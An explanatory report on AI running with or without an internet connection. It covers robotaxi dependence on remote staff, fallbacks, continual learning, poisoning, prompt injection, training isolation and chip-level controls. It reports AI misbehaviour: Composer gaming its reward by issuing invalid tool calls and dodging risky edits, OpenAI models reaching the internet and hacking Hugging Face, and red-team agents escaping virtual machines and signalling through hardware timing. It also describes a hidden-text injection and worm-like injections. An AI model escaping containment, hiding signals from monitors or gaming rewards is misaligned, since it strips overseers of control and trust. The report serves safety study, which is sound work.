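Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics On-Device, a model released in 2025 for robots that handle objects, runs entirely on the robot, so the robot can work in a basement or a factory with no signal. It is less capable than the larger model Google offered to customers who wanted the best results and did not need to run everything on the robot.

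### The San Francisco power cut

Onboard AI can still depend on people elsewhere. On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, including many traffic lights. Waymo's cars could still detect their surroundings and steer. As Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains, they treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, and they crossed more than 7,000 of them that day. But the cars sometimes sent a request for a remote worker to confirm their choice first. So many requests arrived at once that a backlog built up, and some cars waited in the road.

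*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), a filing to state regulators, reports that Waymo's 829 cars in the affected area stopped for more than two minutes 1,593 times, or about twice per car. In 96% of cases the car eventually drove on without anyone having to retrieve it. One stalled car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Firefighters arriving at the burning substation had to move another before more crews could get in. An emergency dispatcher who called Waymo's hotline spent 53 minutes on the call, mostly on hold.

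The city admits that it cannot tell from its records which harm was done by stalled cars and which by the blackout. It found 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars that afternoon and evening, compared with six on the previous Saturday.

Waymo had 70 remote workers for about 3,000 cars nationwide, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026). One worker for every 43 cars may be enough when cars need help at different times, but in a blackout hundreds need it within the same hour. The self-driving expert Philip Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the problem looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. The cars also blocked one another, and Stanford CIS points out that clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if the system treats each car as independent.

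A working connection doesn't help a robotaxi much if nobody answers its requests in time. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that the blackout also knocked out mobile networks, so some cars may have had no connection at all. Waymo's explanation mentions only the backlog of requests. Stopping is usually safe for the passenger, but it can endanger a patient in an ambulance behind the car.

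Waymo has since updated its cars with information about power cuts so that they can cross dark junctions more decisively. This reduces their dependence on remote staff but also removes a human check, though these checks can be wrong. Markey's office cites a federal investigation that found a Waymo car illegally passed a stopped school bus after relying on incorrect information from a remote worker.

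### Whether losing the connection sets a society back by years

If a country that relies on hosted models loses its connection, how far its users fall back depends on their hardware. An organisation with a large open-weight model on its own server would fall back by months, but a programmer with only a laptop could fall back by years, or nearly so, if Brundage is right that AI on personal hardware is that far behind the frontier.

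Most outages are also short. A customer who lost all service during the Amazon outage, the Cloudflare outage and OpenAI's outage of 23 July would have been without it for about 27 hours in nine months, or 0.4% of the time. Many customers could have done other work and caught up later, but even an hour matters to a hospital or an emergency dispatcher, whose work can't wait.

The argument also understates the danger that losing AI would leave an office worse off than it was in 2020. The office then had staff who knew how to work without a chatbot and procedures designed for that, and it may have since lost both.

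There is some evidence that skills fade. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths in the bowel. In examinations done without the AI, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of cases before its introduction and 22.4% afterwards. The drop is worrying, but the study compared different patients at different times, so other factors, such as a heavier workload, may explain part of it. The study also covers only one narrow visual skill, and it doesn't show how quickly lawyers or programmers lose theirs, or how soon any of them would recover with practice.

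The claim that a lost connection would set a society back "years" is strongest when the cut lasts for months, because of a war or a government order like the one that withdrew Fable 5. The Gulf customers who could not legally move their data came closest to this. How far a society fell back would depend on which models it had downloaded, what hardware it owned, and whether anyone remembered the old way of doing things.

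### What a fallback costs and who can supervise it

| Fallback | Main cost | When it fails | Effect on oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A second hosted provider | Engineers' time to build and test the switch | The user's link fails, or both providers do | A host still sees each request, but each host sees only part of the customer's work |
| A second cloud region or company abroad | Paying for spare capacity and copies of data | The user's link fails, or the law keeps the data at home | Hosts keep control, perhaps under another country's law |
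| An open-weight model on a local machine | Hardware, electricity and upkeep, for a weaker model | The machine or its power fails | No outside host can monitor or refuse requests |
| A closed model on the customer's premises | An expensive server and a licence | The machine fails, or a required control connection does | Depends on whether the developer keeps a control connection |

A second provider is the cheapest of these for most businesses, but it needs to be tested in advance. Ticong recommends temporarily removing the main model from a task and checking whether staff can finish it with the fallback, without asking for new access or rewriting their prompts. Even a well-tested fallback would have been little use on 3 September to a company that relied on ChatGPT and Claude.

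An on-premises copy may be less safe than it sounds. Google's connected on-site version of Gemini would stop working during a long internet failure, while the air-gapped version would keep working but Google could not reach it. It is hard to keep a fallback both available and supervised, because one that can run without its control connection can also run without the people who supervise it through that connection.

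One way to reduce the conflict is to use a weaker model as the fallback. A clinic that needs to summarise notes and look up drug doses during an outage can use a small model, which poses less risk of serious misuse than one that can find security flaws in web browsers. The clinic can also keep its own log for inspectors to read later. This approach does not work for companies that need frontier abilities at all times.

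Local machines fail too, and often nobody is on duty to fix them. Amazon's engineers found the source of their outage within 50 minutes, in the middle of the night. A dental practice whose only AI computer breaks on a Friday may wait until Tuesday for a part, which is longer than the 27 hours above. Local equipment may also depend on the cloud for its management. The Amazon outage disrupted some operations of Outposts, the servers that Amazon installs in customers' buildings.

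This is a good argument against relying only on a local machine, but a weaker one against keeping it as a backup. If the two systems fail independently:

share of time with neither = share of time the hosted model is down × share of time the local one is down

Suppose the hosted model is down 0.4% of the time and the local machine, which is less well maintained, is down 1%. If their failures are independent, both would be down together 0.004% of the time, or about 21 minutes a year. Two hosted providers might look even better by this calculation, but they are more likely to share a cloud company, a routing service or a network, and if they do, their failures are not independent. The main thing a local machine and a hosted model may share is the electricity supply, so a backup meant for disasters also needs a battery or a generator.

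## Learning from live data, and the risks of an open connection

Connecting an AI model to the internet does not make it learn from the internet. In nearly all current products, the weights stay fixed from a model's release until a new version replaces it. When a chatbot looks up this morning's train times, the model uses them in its answer but does not retain them. If another traveller asks an hour later, the software has to look them up again.

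Chatbots that seem to remember their users mostly do it without learning either. The software saves a short note, such as "allergic to nuts", and adds it to the model's input at the start of the next conversation. If the user deletes the note, the information is gone, because the weights never changed. This works just as well on a laptop as in a data centre.

A model with fixed weights goes out of date, and developers have three ways to deal with that. Retrieval gives the model newer documents to read when it answers. Periodic retraining replaces the weights with a newer set. Continual learning keeps adjusting the weights while people use the model.

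| Route | What changes | Connection it needs | How often | Can local hardware do it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | The text in front of the model | A data connection, or none if the documents are already on the machine | At each question that needs it | Yes |
| Periodic retraining | All the weights, in a new version | A download, or a portable drive | Typically every few months | It can run the new version but not train it from scratch |
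| Continual learning | The weights, a little at a time | A steady flow of examples to wherever the training happens | Every few hours or days | Only for small models or small changes |

### A question about last week

Suppose that on a Monday someone asks an AI what the central bank did to interest rates the previous Thursday.

A model on a laptop with no connection cannot find out the result of a recent rate decision. Its training data end months earlier, at a date called the knowledge cutoff. A well-trained model will say that the decision falls after its cutoff. A worse one will give the last rate in its training data as if it were current, and the user may not notice, because the answer is fluent and used to be true.

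A local model with a search tool can answer in five steps:

1. The model reads the question and writes a search query instead of an answer.
2. A program on the laptop sends the query to a search company.
3. The program downloads a few of the pages in the results.
4. It adds their text to the conversation.
5. The model reads everything and writes its answer.

The laptop needs a data connection for a few seconds, and no help from the model's developer. It does need spare memory. Five news articles of 2,000 tokens each add 10,000 tokens to the conversation. At the rate Epoch AI assumed for a model with 27 billion weights, the intermediate results for that much text take up about 8 GB, more than half as much as the weights themselves. (Newer models need less.)

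A hosted model with search goes through the same steps in a data centre. The user depends on two connections, their own link to the provider and the provider's link to the web. The provider also sees the whole conversation, whereas with a local model the search company sees only the query. But the user gets a stronger model, which is more likely to notice that one of the articles is about last year's decision.

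OpenAI's own tests suggest that web search can make models much more accurate on factual questions and nearly close the gap between a large model and a small one. In 2024 OpenAI published SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions with one correct answer each. Without search, its GPT-4o model answered about 38% of them correctly, and the smaller GPT-4o mini about 9%. In March 2025 OpenAI reported scores of 90% and 88% for versions of the two models that could search the web.

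That is encouraging for anyone with a small local model, but SimpleQA favours search. OpenAI chose questions that its earlier models tended to get wrong, and each answer had to be available on the web. The answers also had to stay the same over time, so the test measures knowledge of obscure facts rather than recent ones. The case for a small model with search is, if anything, stronger for recent facts, because a larger model has no more information than a small one about events after its cutoff. The result doesn't extend to long agent tasks, where the hard part is usually deciding what to do with the information.

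Retrieval can work without a live connection. For example, a laptop can search a downloaded encyclopedia or a folder of manuals. Hosted services can also search stored pages instead of the live web. Search Engine Roundtable quotes OpenAI's description of "offline web search", a setting for some ChatGPT workspaces that limits the model to pages OpenAI has already indexed and stored. OpenAI recommends it for general research but not for work that needs real-time information or evidence fit for an audit. With this setting, the question about interest rates would get a correct answer only if OpenAI had stored a suitable page since Thursday.

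### New versions of the weights

Search is a poor substitute for some kinds of training. A programmer can give a model the manual for a new programming language, but the model has to reread it for every task, and its code will probably still be clumsier than in a language it was trained on. Fixing that requires more training, which changes the model's weights.

In periodic retraining, the developer collects and filters newer data, then either trains the old model further or starts a new one. The developer then trains the resulting model to follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests, tests it and releases it. OpenAI trained its GPT-5.6 models on public web pages, licensed data, data from its users and material from human trainers, according to *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Family, New Ways to Train Robots, Models Invoking Models*. A conversation with a chatbot can therefore influence a later model,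 but only if the developer selects it for training, and typically months later.

Customers of a hosted service get new versions automatically, while the owner of a local model has to download them. At 100 megabits a second, the 17 GB file for Qwen3.8 27B takes about 23 minutes. Staff at a site with no connection can bring the file in on a drive. One such download every few months is therefore enough to keep a local model roughly current with open-weight releases.

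Making the new version is much harder than downloading it. Two rules of thumb give the cost of training a model further on new text:

operations = 6 × number of weights × number of tokens

memory in bytes = 16 × number of weights

On a personal computer, memory is a larger obstacle to training than processing speed. Training uses 16 bytes per weight to store the weight itself, the correction calculated for it, and running averages of past corrections. A model with 27 billion weights therefore needs 432 GB, more than thirteen times the memory of the best gaming card. Training on ten million tokens, about as much text as 75 long novels, would take 1.6 × 10^18 operations. At 10^14 operations a second, an optimistic rate for a gaming card, that would take four and a half hours.

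Owners get round the memory limit with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of extra ones, often less than 1% as many. A law firm can use it to teach a local model the firm's house style over a weekend. LoRA is less reliable for adding a large body of new facts, so retrieval is usually better for those.

### A model that changes every five hours

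Cursor, which makes an AI-assisted code editor, has shortened the cycle from months to hours. It began with Tab, a model that predicts a programmer's next edit and handles more than 400 million requests a day. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain) describes how the company trains Tab on the suggestions that programmers accept or reject. The method is reinforcement learning (RL), in which an algorithm adjusts a model's weights to make its better-rewarded attempts more likely.

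In 2026 Cursor applied the same idea to Composer, a model that carries out whole programming tasks. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe the cycle in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. Cursor releases a version of Composer and collects billions of tokens from people's work with it. Software turns the users' reactions into rewards, and an algorithm uses these to adjust all the model's weights. Cursor then tests the new version and releases it if nothing has got significantly worse. The process takes about five hours, so the model can change several times a day.

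To measure the gain, Cursor gave different versions of Composer 1.5 to different users. The model's edits survived in users' code 2.28% more often, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and users waited 10.3% less. These are modest improvements, and Cursor measured them itself. The first two measure how well the model suits its users and the third measures speed. None measures knowledge of recent events, for which users would still need search.

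Even here, the copy of the model that answers a request does not learn from it. Cursor's servers train a new version separately, so an edit that a programmer rejects at noon may influence the version that arrives in the evening. This form of "continual learning" is very frequent retraining on a narrow kind of data.

This method also works far better for a host than for the owner of one machine. Jackson and colleagues describe the reward as noisy and say the method needs large batches of examples to make progress. The $4,000 desktop discussed earlier would have to run day and night for more than a year and a half to generate one billion tokens, while Cursor collects several billion in each cycle. A company whose customers run its model on their own machines, with no connection back to the company, gets none of this information.

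### Forgetting

Companies do not simply keep training their models on each day's news, partly because new learning can destroy old learning. Many facts and skills share the same weights in a neural network, so an adjustment that improves one answer can spoil others. In 1989, the psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described an extreme case in which a small network learned to add one to a number, then lost most of that ability when they taught it to add two.

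Large language models still have this problem. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Lin and colleagues (2025) taught a model new facts and then measured how far its score fell on an older set of general questions. The score fell by 89% when they updated all the weights and by 71% when they used LoRA. They then tried a method that changes only the few parts of a memory component that matter most for the new facts. The model learned just as much, and its score on the older questions fell by only 11%.

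This is good evidence that forgetting depends heavily on the training method, and that better methods can reduce it a great deal. But the experiment used a small model, and most existing models lack the memory component. Even an 11% loss would be serious if it happened with every update.

An older remedy is to mix some of the original training examples in with the new ones, so that the model keeps training on what it already does well. This is easiest for the model's developer. Someone else running an open-weight model usually doesn't have the original training data and would have to guess at a suitable mixture.

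Tests can catch forgetting only in the areas they cover. Cursor's tests are mainly about programming, which is reasonable for a programming model. A general chatbot would need tests in medicine, law, dozens of languages and many other areas before each release, which becomes expensive at five releases a day.

### Learning on many devices without collecting the data

Federated learning is a compromise between training in one place and leaving every device to learn alone. McMahan and colleagues at Google set out the basic method in 2017, and Google has used it to improve word suggestions on its phone keyboard. It has four steps:

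1. A central server sends the current weights to a group of phones.
2. Each phone trains its copy on what its owner has typed, usually while it is charging and on Wi-Fi.
3. Each phone sends back its changes to the weights and keeps the text.
4. The server averages the changes and starts again with the new weights.

Phones with more examples count for more in the average. If n is the total number of examples and phone k has n_k of them, then:

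new weight = sum over all phones of (n_k ÷ n) × phone k's weight

Suppose one phone with 100 examples moves a weight to 0.2, and another with 300 examples moves it to 0.6. The new value is (100 × 0.2 + 300 × 0.6) ÷ 400 = 0.5.

The phones need a connection only for the exchange, perhaps once a night, and can suggest words without one. The method suits small models. At 16 bits each, 27 billion weights take up 54 GB, which would take 12 hours to upload over a home connection at 10 megabits a second. Compression reduces this. The internet-based training runs that Rahman studied rely on similar averaging, but with much better chips than a phone has.

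Keeping the text on the phone protects privacy less than it seems to. Researchers have reconstructed training examples from the changes a device sends back. Cryptography can help by revealing only the total of many phones' changes to the server, but this also makes it harder to spot a phone that is sending harmful changes on purpose.

Federated learning also leaves control with the company that runs the server. The data stays on the owner's phone, but the company decides what to train, which phones take part and when to distribute the result.

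### The tested model and the running model

A test result applies to one set of weights. If an outside laboratory takes two weeks to examine a version of Composer, Cursor could release 67 newer ones in the meantime. Each may be nearly identical to the last, but small changes add up, and the laboratory's report would describe a model that nobody still used.

The Pentagon's cloud suppliers test each new version of Claude before the department approves it. That procedure would not work for a model that changes every five hours. A regulator could instead approve the process for updating the model, for example by requiring certain tests before each update and limiting how much the model may differ from the last version that outsiders examined. This would require more trust in the developer, because it would run most of the tests.

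An advantage of a local copy is that its user can keep the same version of the model. A hospital that tested an open-weight model in May can run exactly the same file in December and use a checksum to prove it. Customers of a hosted model can often choose a dated version, but the provider decides how long to offer it.

Frequent updates can also lead to reward hacking, in which a model in training finds a way to earn rewards without doing what its developer wanted. Composer did this at least twice. In one case, Cursor had been discarding examples in which Composer gave an invalid command to one of its tools, such as the one that reads files. Composer learned to give invalid commands on purpose when it was likely to fail at a task, because it then received no penalty. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid commands as failures.

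The other habit was harder to notice. Composer's reward depended partly on the edits it made, and it received no penalty for code it did not write, so it began to put off risky edits by asking the user questions. Some questions are useful, but without a correction the model would have made far fewer edits. Cursor noticed the change through monitoring and altered the reward.

Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make cheating easier to catch, because a model can fool a simulated test more easily than it can fool a person who needs working code. This is plausible for code, which users can run, but less convincing for health or financial advice, where a user may be pleased with a bad answer for years. In both examples, users were working with the flawed versions before Cursor corrected them.

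### Poisoned data

Anyone who can publish a web page can try to influence a model that trains on the web. Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft put on Twitter in March 2016, is the famous early case. Users sent it racist and abusive messages, it began to produce similar ones, and Microsoft withdrew it within a day. Today's chatbots do not normally adapt so directly to what strangers write, but later models may train on it.

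An attacker may need very few documents to corrupt a model. In 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that planting about 250 documents in a model's training data was enough to make it produce gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared. The number stayed roughly the same for models from 600 million to 13 billion weights, although the largest trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. Developers therefore cannot assume that a large amount of good data will offset a little bad data. However, gibberish is fairly harmless, and the experiment did not establish that the same number of documents could plant a dangerous behaviour in a frontier model.

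Ordinary writing about AI can also affect how a model behaves. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), adding artificial documents about misbehaving AI systems to the training text made a model misbehave noticeably more. Adding documents about well-behaved AI reduced its misbehaviour score from 45% to 9%. Later training weakened these effects but did not remove them.

This study examined the balance of subjects in the data by deliberately increasing the share of particular documents, so it doesn't measure the effect of a normal year of news. It still gives developers a reason to check fresh web data carefully, because that data now includes many reports of AI systems breaking rules. A developer that retrains twice a year has time to do this, but one that trains on billions of new tokens every five hours has to rely on automatic filters.

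### Hostile instructions

A hostile page can also affect a model whose weights never change, through an attack called prompt injection. Suppose someone asks an agent with access to their email to compare hotels. One hotel's page contains a line in white text on a white background telling any AI that reads it to forward the user's latest messages to an attacker's address. The model receives the user's request and the page as a single stream of tokens, and has no certain way to distinguish instructions from material it should only read. If it follows the hidden instruction, the attacker receives the user's messages.

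Willison has pointed out that this kind of theft requires three things: private data, text from an untrusted source, and a way to send information out. A model on a disconnected laptop may have the private data but has no way to send it to an attacker. A local model with web search and access to the user's mail has all three, so it can leak as badly as a hosted one. People who run AI at home for privacy can lose much of that benefit when they add a search tool.

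Giving a model stored copies of web pages blocks one way for an attacker to steal data. On the live web, a page can contain instructions for the model to open an address with the user's secret written into it, and the owner of that address receives the secret when the model makes the request. With a cached copy of the web, the request never reaches the attacker's server. The model can still read hostile text, however, and may act on it through email or another tool.

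OpenAI has found that such instructions can spread from one AI to another. 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) describes an OpenAI report from 25 September on "self-replicating" prompt injections, which spread much like a computer worm. An agent reads a hostile instruction and includes it in its own output, and the next agent to read that output does the same. OpenAI produced these injections in simulations that set an attacking model against a defending one, and observed no real-world effects. It published the report because the attack was new. The report is good evidence that the attack is possible, but it provides no evidence that such instructions are already circulating on the web.

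A host can protect all its customers from these attacks the same day by adding one filter, while a local user has to install an update. But a page that gets past the host's filter can affect very many people, and a worm-like instruction spreads most easily where many agents read one another's work.

### Training without the live internet

The dangers described so far come in through the connection, but the argument for isolating a model is mainly about what it might do to systems outside. That concern goes back to old proposals for keeping an AI in a box. In July 2026, OpenAI models under test reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, as Fatimah reported in *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (2026).

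OpenAI then stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, though customers could still use its products. When it announced the pause on 18 August, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. According to *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026), this was the first time the company had paused part of its AI development because of safety concerns.

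The attack was only part of the reason for the new safeguards. OpenAI also had early evidence that Astra, an unreleased model not involved in the attack, might have reached the level of hacking ability the company calls "critical". It told reporters that the safeguards were not a direct reaction to the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI estimated that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power that the monitored models use, or roughly one extra chip for every five running a model.

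On 20 September, a model got online during training through a badly configured server, and OpenAI paused its most advanced training again, this time for 11 days. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that the upgrades after the July attack had proved insufficient.

On 23 October, OpenAI announced its switch to a stored copy of the web for frontier training. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI cuts live internet from all frontier model training* that this restriction will remain until the company has better safeguards. 日本時事新聞 reported that in mid-November the company still described training as offline. Anthropic had taken a similar step on 9 October, when it cut live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

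### Whether training needs a live connection

The largest stage of training does not need an open internet connection. Developers collect and filter web pages beforehand, then train the model on their stored copies. The live web matters mainly in reinforcement learning, when a model practises tasks such as finding an answer online.

For much of that practice, a stored web may even be better. The same search returns the same pages every time, so researchers can compare two versions of a model fairly. With a live search engine, a model's score could change because a website had changed. Researchers can also remove pages from a stored web that give away the answers.

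A stored copy is much less useful for practising tasks in which a website has to respond, such as booking a flight, filling in a tax form or negotiating with a seller. Developers can build imitation websites for these tasks, but an imitation leaves out some of what happens on the real one. Similarly, Jackson and colleagues find it fairly easy to simulate a programmer's computer but much harder to simulate the programmer, so they train on real use.

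Cursor trains on live use and OpenAI cuts the connection, but a developer can combine the two approaches by recording how people use a finished model, checking the records and moving them into an isolated training system later. The model in training then receives the information after a delay and has no live connection through which to act. The developer loses some speed. Jackson and colleagues want their data to come from the same version of the model that they are training, and an inspection lasting several days would make that impossible at Cursor's pace.

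OpenAI's decision is fairly good evidence that a frontier developer can train models without the live web. The company has strong competitors and good reason to avoid a rule that would ruin its models, and it resumed frontier training under the new arrangements. OpenAI calls the rule temporary, which suggests that it sees some value in live access, but the decision doesn't show how much. A developer could measure that value by training two otherwise identical models, one on the live web and one on a stored copy, and testing both on real websites afterwards. The experiment would recreate the risk that the rule is meant to avoid, so a developer would have to run it with a weaker model.

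### How isolated the models really are

"Offline" in this case still allows some outside connections. Constantin reports that a full air gap is not yet possible, because the tests need these links to run and to let people watch them. A control connection is useful for safety because it lets OpenAI's staff monitor the model from outside and stop its jobs remotely, but it is also a route out of the test environment.

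OpenAI therefore tested the new barriers by attacking them. It set teams of its strongest models to work on getting online, crossing internal security boundaries and passing messages between tasks that were supposed to be separate. The exercise used hundreds of billions of tokens. Some agents combined several software flaws to escape from the small virtual machines that confined them. Others communicated between separate machines through the timing of shared hardware. (One task can keep a shared component busy or idle in a pattern, and another can read the pattern by measuring its own delays.)

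The agents found no easy way out that OpenAI's monitors would miss. OpenAI reported flaws and sent fixes to several open-source projects, including the Linux kernel, and began monitoring for hidden signals. This was a serious test, and the fixes also help others who use the same software. The test's main weakness is that it can only reveal flaws that current models can find, and OpenAI expects future models to find others.

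Cutting off the internet does not separate copies of a model from one another, because signals can still pass between machines. Thousands of agents in one data centre can share hardware even if none of them can reach a website. A single model on a disconnected laptop has no other copies to signal to, but nobody is monitoring it.

OpenAI limits its strictest isolation to research because, according to its *Securing our frontier model training environment*, models in development may not yet have completed their safety training. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* sets out three stages. OpenAI contains a model during research, then tests whether it behaves as intended and monitors it closely while its staff use it, and adds protection against misuse and misbehaviour when the public gets access. This is reasonable if the safety training works and the tests are good. But a dangerous model that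 got through both the tests and the period of staff use would have millions of users and a live connection to the web.

Once a model is trained, how much it needs an internet connection depends on the work. A historian translating old letters loses almost nothing by using an offline model, and a pharmacist can manage with a drug database delivered on a drive each week. A currency trader needs the live connection, and has to accept that some of the pages the model reads may be written to deceive it.

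## Building controls into the chips

When someone runs an open-weight model on their own server, no hosting company can read the requests or end the service. Some researchers want to build part of that missing oversight into the chips, because fine-tuning can remove a model's safeguards but does not change the chip. A chip could prove which software it is running, show roughly where it is, count its calculations, or stop working unless somebody renews its licence. The owner would keep the machine and the data, but a government or other licensing body would have a limited connection for controlling the chip, which need not run over the internet.

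### Attestation, location checks and metering

Most of these proposals start from attestation, which some commercial chips already support. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes the version on Nvidia's H100. The factory fuses secret keys into each chip. When the machine starts, the chip checks that its firmware, the low-level software that runs the hardware, carries a valid signature. An outsider who wants proof of what software the chip has loaded then sends it a random number. The chip returns that number with a short code computed from the software, and signs the reply with its key. Because the reply includes the random number, the outsider can tell that it isn't a recording of an earlier one.

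Attestation identifies a program but may reveal little about how its owner uses it. A program that accepts any weights file and any question produces the same attestation code whether it is summarising contracts or planning a cyberattack.

A location check adds a stopwatch to this exchange. No signal travels faster than light, so the delay limits how far away the chip can be:

greatest possible distance = speed of light × round-trip delay ÷ 2

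If a server in Singapore gets a signed reply from a chip after 2 milliseconds, the chip is within 300 km. A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 km away, would need at least 17 milliseconds to reply. A slow reply proves much less, because a congested network also causes delays. The method can therefore confirm that a chip is where it should be, but it can't show that a chip has been smuggled. An owner who managed to extract the chip's key could also have a computer in Singapore answer for it.

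Ansari cites an estimate that several dozen such servers would be enough and would cost less than $1 million in total over several years. Dorsey (2026) notes in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* that developers have already demonstrated the method on H100s.

Metering means counting the operations a chip performs, so that an inspector can check a developer's claim about the size of a training run. The H100 already has counters that do this, but Nvidia designed them for finding faults, and firmware can access them. Ansari considers them adequate for cooperative companies but weak against anyone determined to cheat. A stronger design, called FlexHEG, puts a second processor in a tamper-proof case, where it monitors everything that enters or leaves the AI chip. Nobody has published how much this would slow the chip down.

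A third design, by the researcher James Petrie, spreads about 10,000 small security circuits across the chip. Each needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so together they would use about 0.5% of the 80 billion on an H100. Each circuit controls a piece of the chip's essential logic and has an allowance that shrinks as the chip works. When the allowance reaches zero, the circuit stops that logic and the chip fails. Under a RAND proposal, chips would instead slow to 1% of their normal speed when a licence expires. Licensing of this kind already exists commercially, as Intel sells a product that uses licences to unlock features of its processors.

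### Renewing a licence by hand

Suppose that a government archive runs an open-weight model on a server with no outside connection, and that the server's chips need a licence. One renewal could work like this:

1. Each chip generates a new random number and displays it with its serial number.
2. A member of staff copies these to a portable drive, takes it to a connected computer and sends them to the licensing body.
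3. The licensing body checks its records, for example to see whether anyone has reported the chips stolen. It then writes a short message with the serial number, the random number and a new allowance, and signs it with a secret key.
4. The member of staff carries the signed message back to the server.
5. The chip checks the signature against a matching public key that the factory built into its permanent memory. It also checks that the serial number and random number are its own, so that nobody can reuse an old licence or borrow another machine's.
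6. The chip resets its allowance and starts counting down again.

The licensing body learns that the chips are still in use, and perhaps how much work they have done, but it never sees the archive's documents or questions.

An isolated machine needs a reliable way to detect when its licence has run out. Its owner can set an ordinary clock back, so it is simpler to limit the licence by operations than by days. At the rate used earlier for an H100, a chip running continuously performs about 10^21 operations in 30 days. A licence for that many operations would last 60 days on a chip that is idle half the time. Gomes points to another option, Keyfort, a research prototype that keeps trusted time inside a protected part of a processor.

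### How long a licence should last

A licensing body cannot recall a signed code from a machine it cannot reach. It can only refuse to issue the next one. If each renewal restarts the full period, two simple rules follow:

longest outage the owner can always survive = licence length − time between renewals

longest wait before the machine stops = licence length

| Licence | Renewed | Outage the owner can always survive | Longest wait for a shutdown |
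|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes (like Google's connected on-site Gemini) | Continually | About 30 minutes | 30 minutes |
| 1 day | Every hour | 23 hours | 1 day |
| 30 days | Every week | 23 days | 30 days |
| 1 year | Every month | About 11 months | 1 year |

A hospital would want one of the longer licences, since a storm or a war could cut it off for weeks. But in an emergency, waiting even a day for a licence to expire would be a slow way to stop an AI. OpenAI can stop its own research jobs within 35 seconds of a decision. Its agents needed only 88 hours for the Navier–Stokes problem, so a 30-day licence would leave time for eight projects of that length.

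The licensing body could issue licences of different lengths to different machines. A cluster of 10,000 chips could have a licence of a few hours, because it can do far more harm than one server and nearly always has staff and a network. A clinic's server could have a licence of several months. The wait for a licence to expire matters only if the owner refuses to cooperate, because a willing owner can turn the machine off.

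### Which of these mechanisms exist

Ansari reviewed 20 ways of governing AI through hardware and rated how close each is to use.

| Rating | What is still missing | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | No new technology | Cloud usage records, power monitoring, physical inspection, export controls |
| Near-term | Engineering work, but no basic research | Location checks by signal delay, chip registries, attestation that builds on existing commercial features |
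| Requires R&D | Working prototypes | Metering that resists cheating, off-switches, licences that the hardware enforces, attestation that withstands a hostile state |
| Speculative | A clear way to build it | Training runs that start only when several parties sign, limits inside chips on how fast they exchange data |

Most of the mature mechanisms work from outside the chip, through a cloud company, an electricity meter or an inspector. Mechanisms that would govern a local machine without a host's help are largely unbuilt. Ansari finds that international treaties would likewise rely most on the least developed mechanisms.

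Ansari cites an estimate by Aarne and colleagues that leading chip companies would need 18 months to 4 years to develop full metering, which would then take about 4 more years to become widespread. A programme that began in December 2026 would therefore finish between the middle of 2032 and the end of 2034. AI might speed up the design work, but owners would still take years to replace their chips. Open-weight models trail the best hosted ones by months, which is much less time than metering would take to become widespread.

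The delay also matters because the controls may become harder to impose. Governments could impose them fairly easily today because TSMC, Samsung and Intel make nearly all the most advanced chips. But China is spending heavily to build its own industry, and rules that bind only those three companies will achieve less if others make advanced chips too. Ansari thinks the controls will take about as long to develop as governments have left to impose them.

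Researchers disagree about how hard the engineering is. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version of FlexHEG will work, though early versions may be less secure. Sastry and colleagues call remote enforcement through hardware "highly speculative". Gomes thinks the main obstacle is persuading chip companies to take part. He is probably right about location checks, but Ansari's ratings suggest that engineering is also a serious obstacle for off-switches.

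### Tying the strongest models to particular machines

Gomes would begin with three rules for new chips that support attestation. First, any training run above a set size would produce a signed record of the computing power used and the chips involved. Second, the most capable models, roughly those at the current frontier, could run only as approved copies on attested machines. Third, the hardware would regularly report that it was following the rules. A machine that missed a report would lose some of its abilities but not shut down immediately.

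For sites with no connection, Gomes proposes offline licences like the one described above. As a further check, inspectors would read a log kept in protected memory. He compares this to nuclear safeguards, which also combine monitoring with inspections.

The second rule is the most ambitious. A developer could enforce it by encrypting the weights and releasing the key only to a chip that had proved its identity and what software it was running. Anyone who copied the file to another machine would then be unable to read the weights. Gomes cites two prototypes that provide part of this. TALOS stops people from cloning a protected program, and Keyfort can move one between machines in 0.7 seconds. But Keyfort moved at most 16 kilobytes in its test, while GLM 5.2 needs 372 gigabytes even at 4 bits per weight. Moving only the key would avoid much of this problem, though the weights must still be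 readable inside the chips while the model runs.

This rule is also hard to reconcile with Gomes's support for open weights as a way to escape dependence on foreign providers. If a frontier model works only on approved machines with current licences, the country depends on a licensing body instead of a cloud company. If the developer publishes the weights unencrypted, anyone can run them on an older chip that doesn't enforce the rule. For frontier models, the proposal is closer to letting customers run closed models on their own premises than to publishing weights.

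### Confidential computing

Chip controls allow some of the oversight of local machines that a host has over its own servers. Confidential computing tries to make a hosted model as private as one running on the customer's own machine. Suppose a customer wants to ask a hosted model about a contract. The customer's software first requests an attestation, which it uses to check that the server is running the expected program. It then encrypts the contract so that only a protected area inside the server can open it. The model reads the contract and writes its answer inside that area, and the answer is encrypted before it leaves, so the cloud company's staff see only encrypted data.

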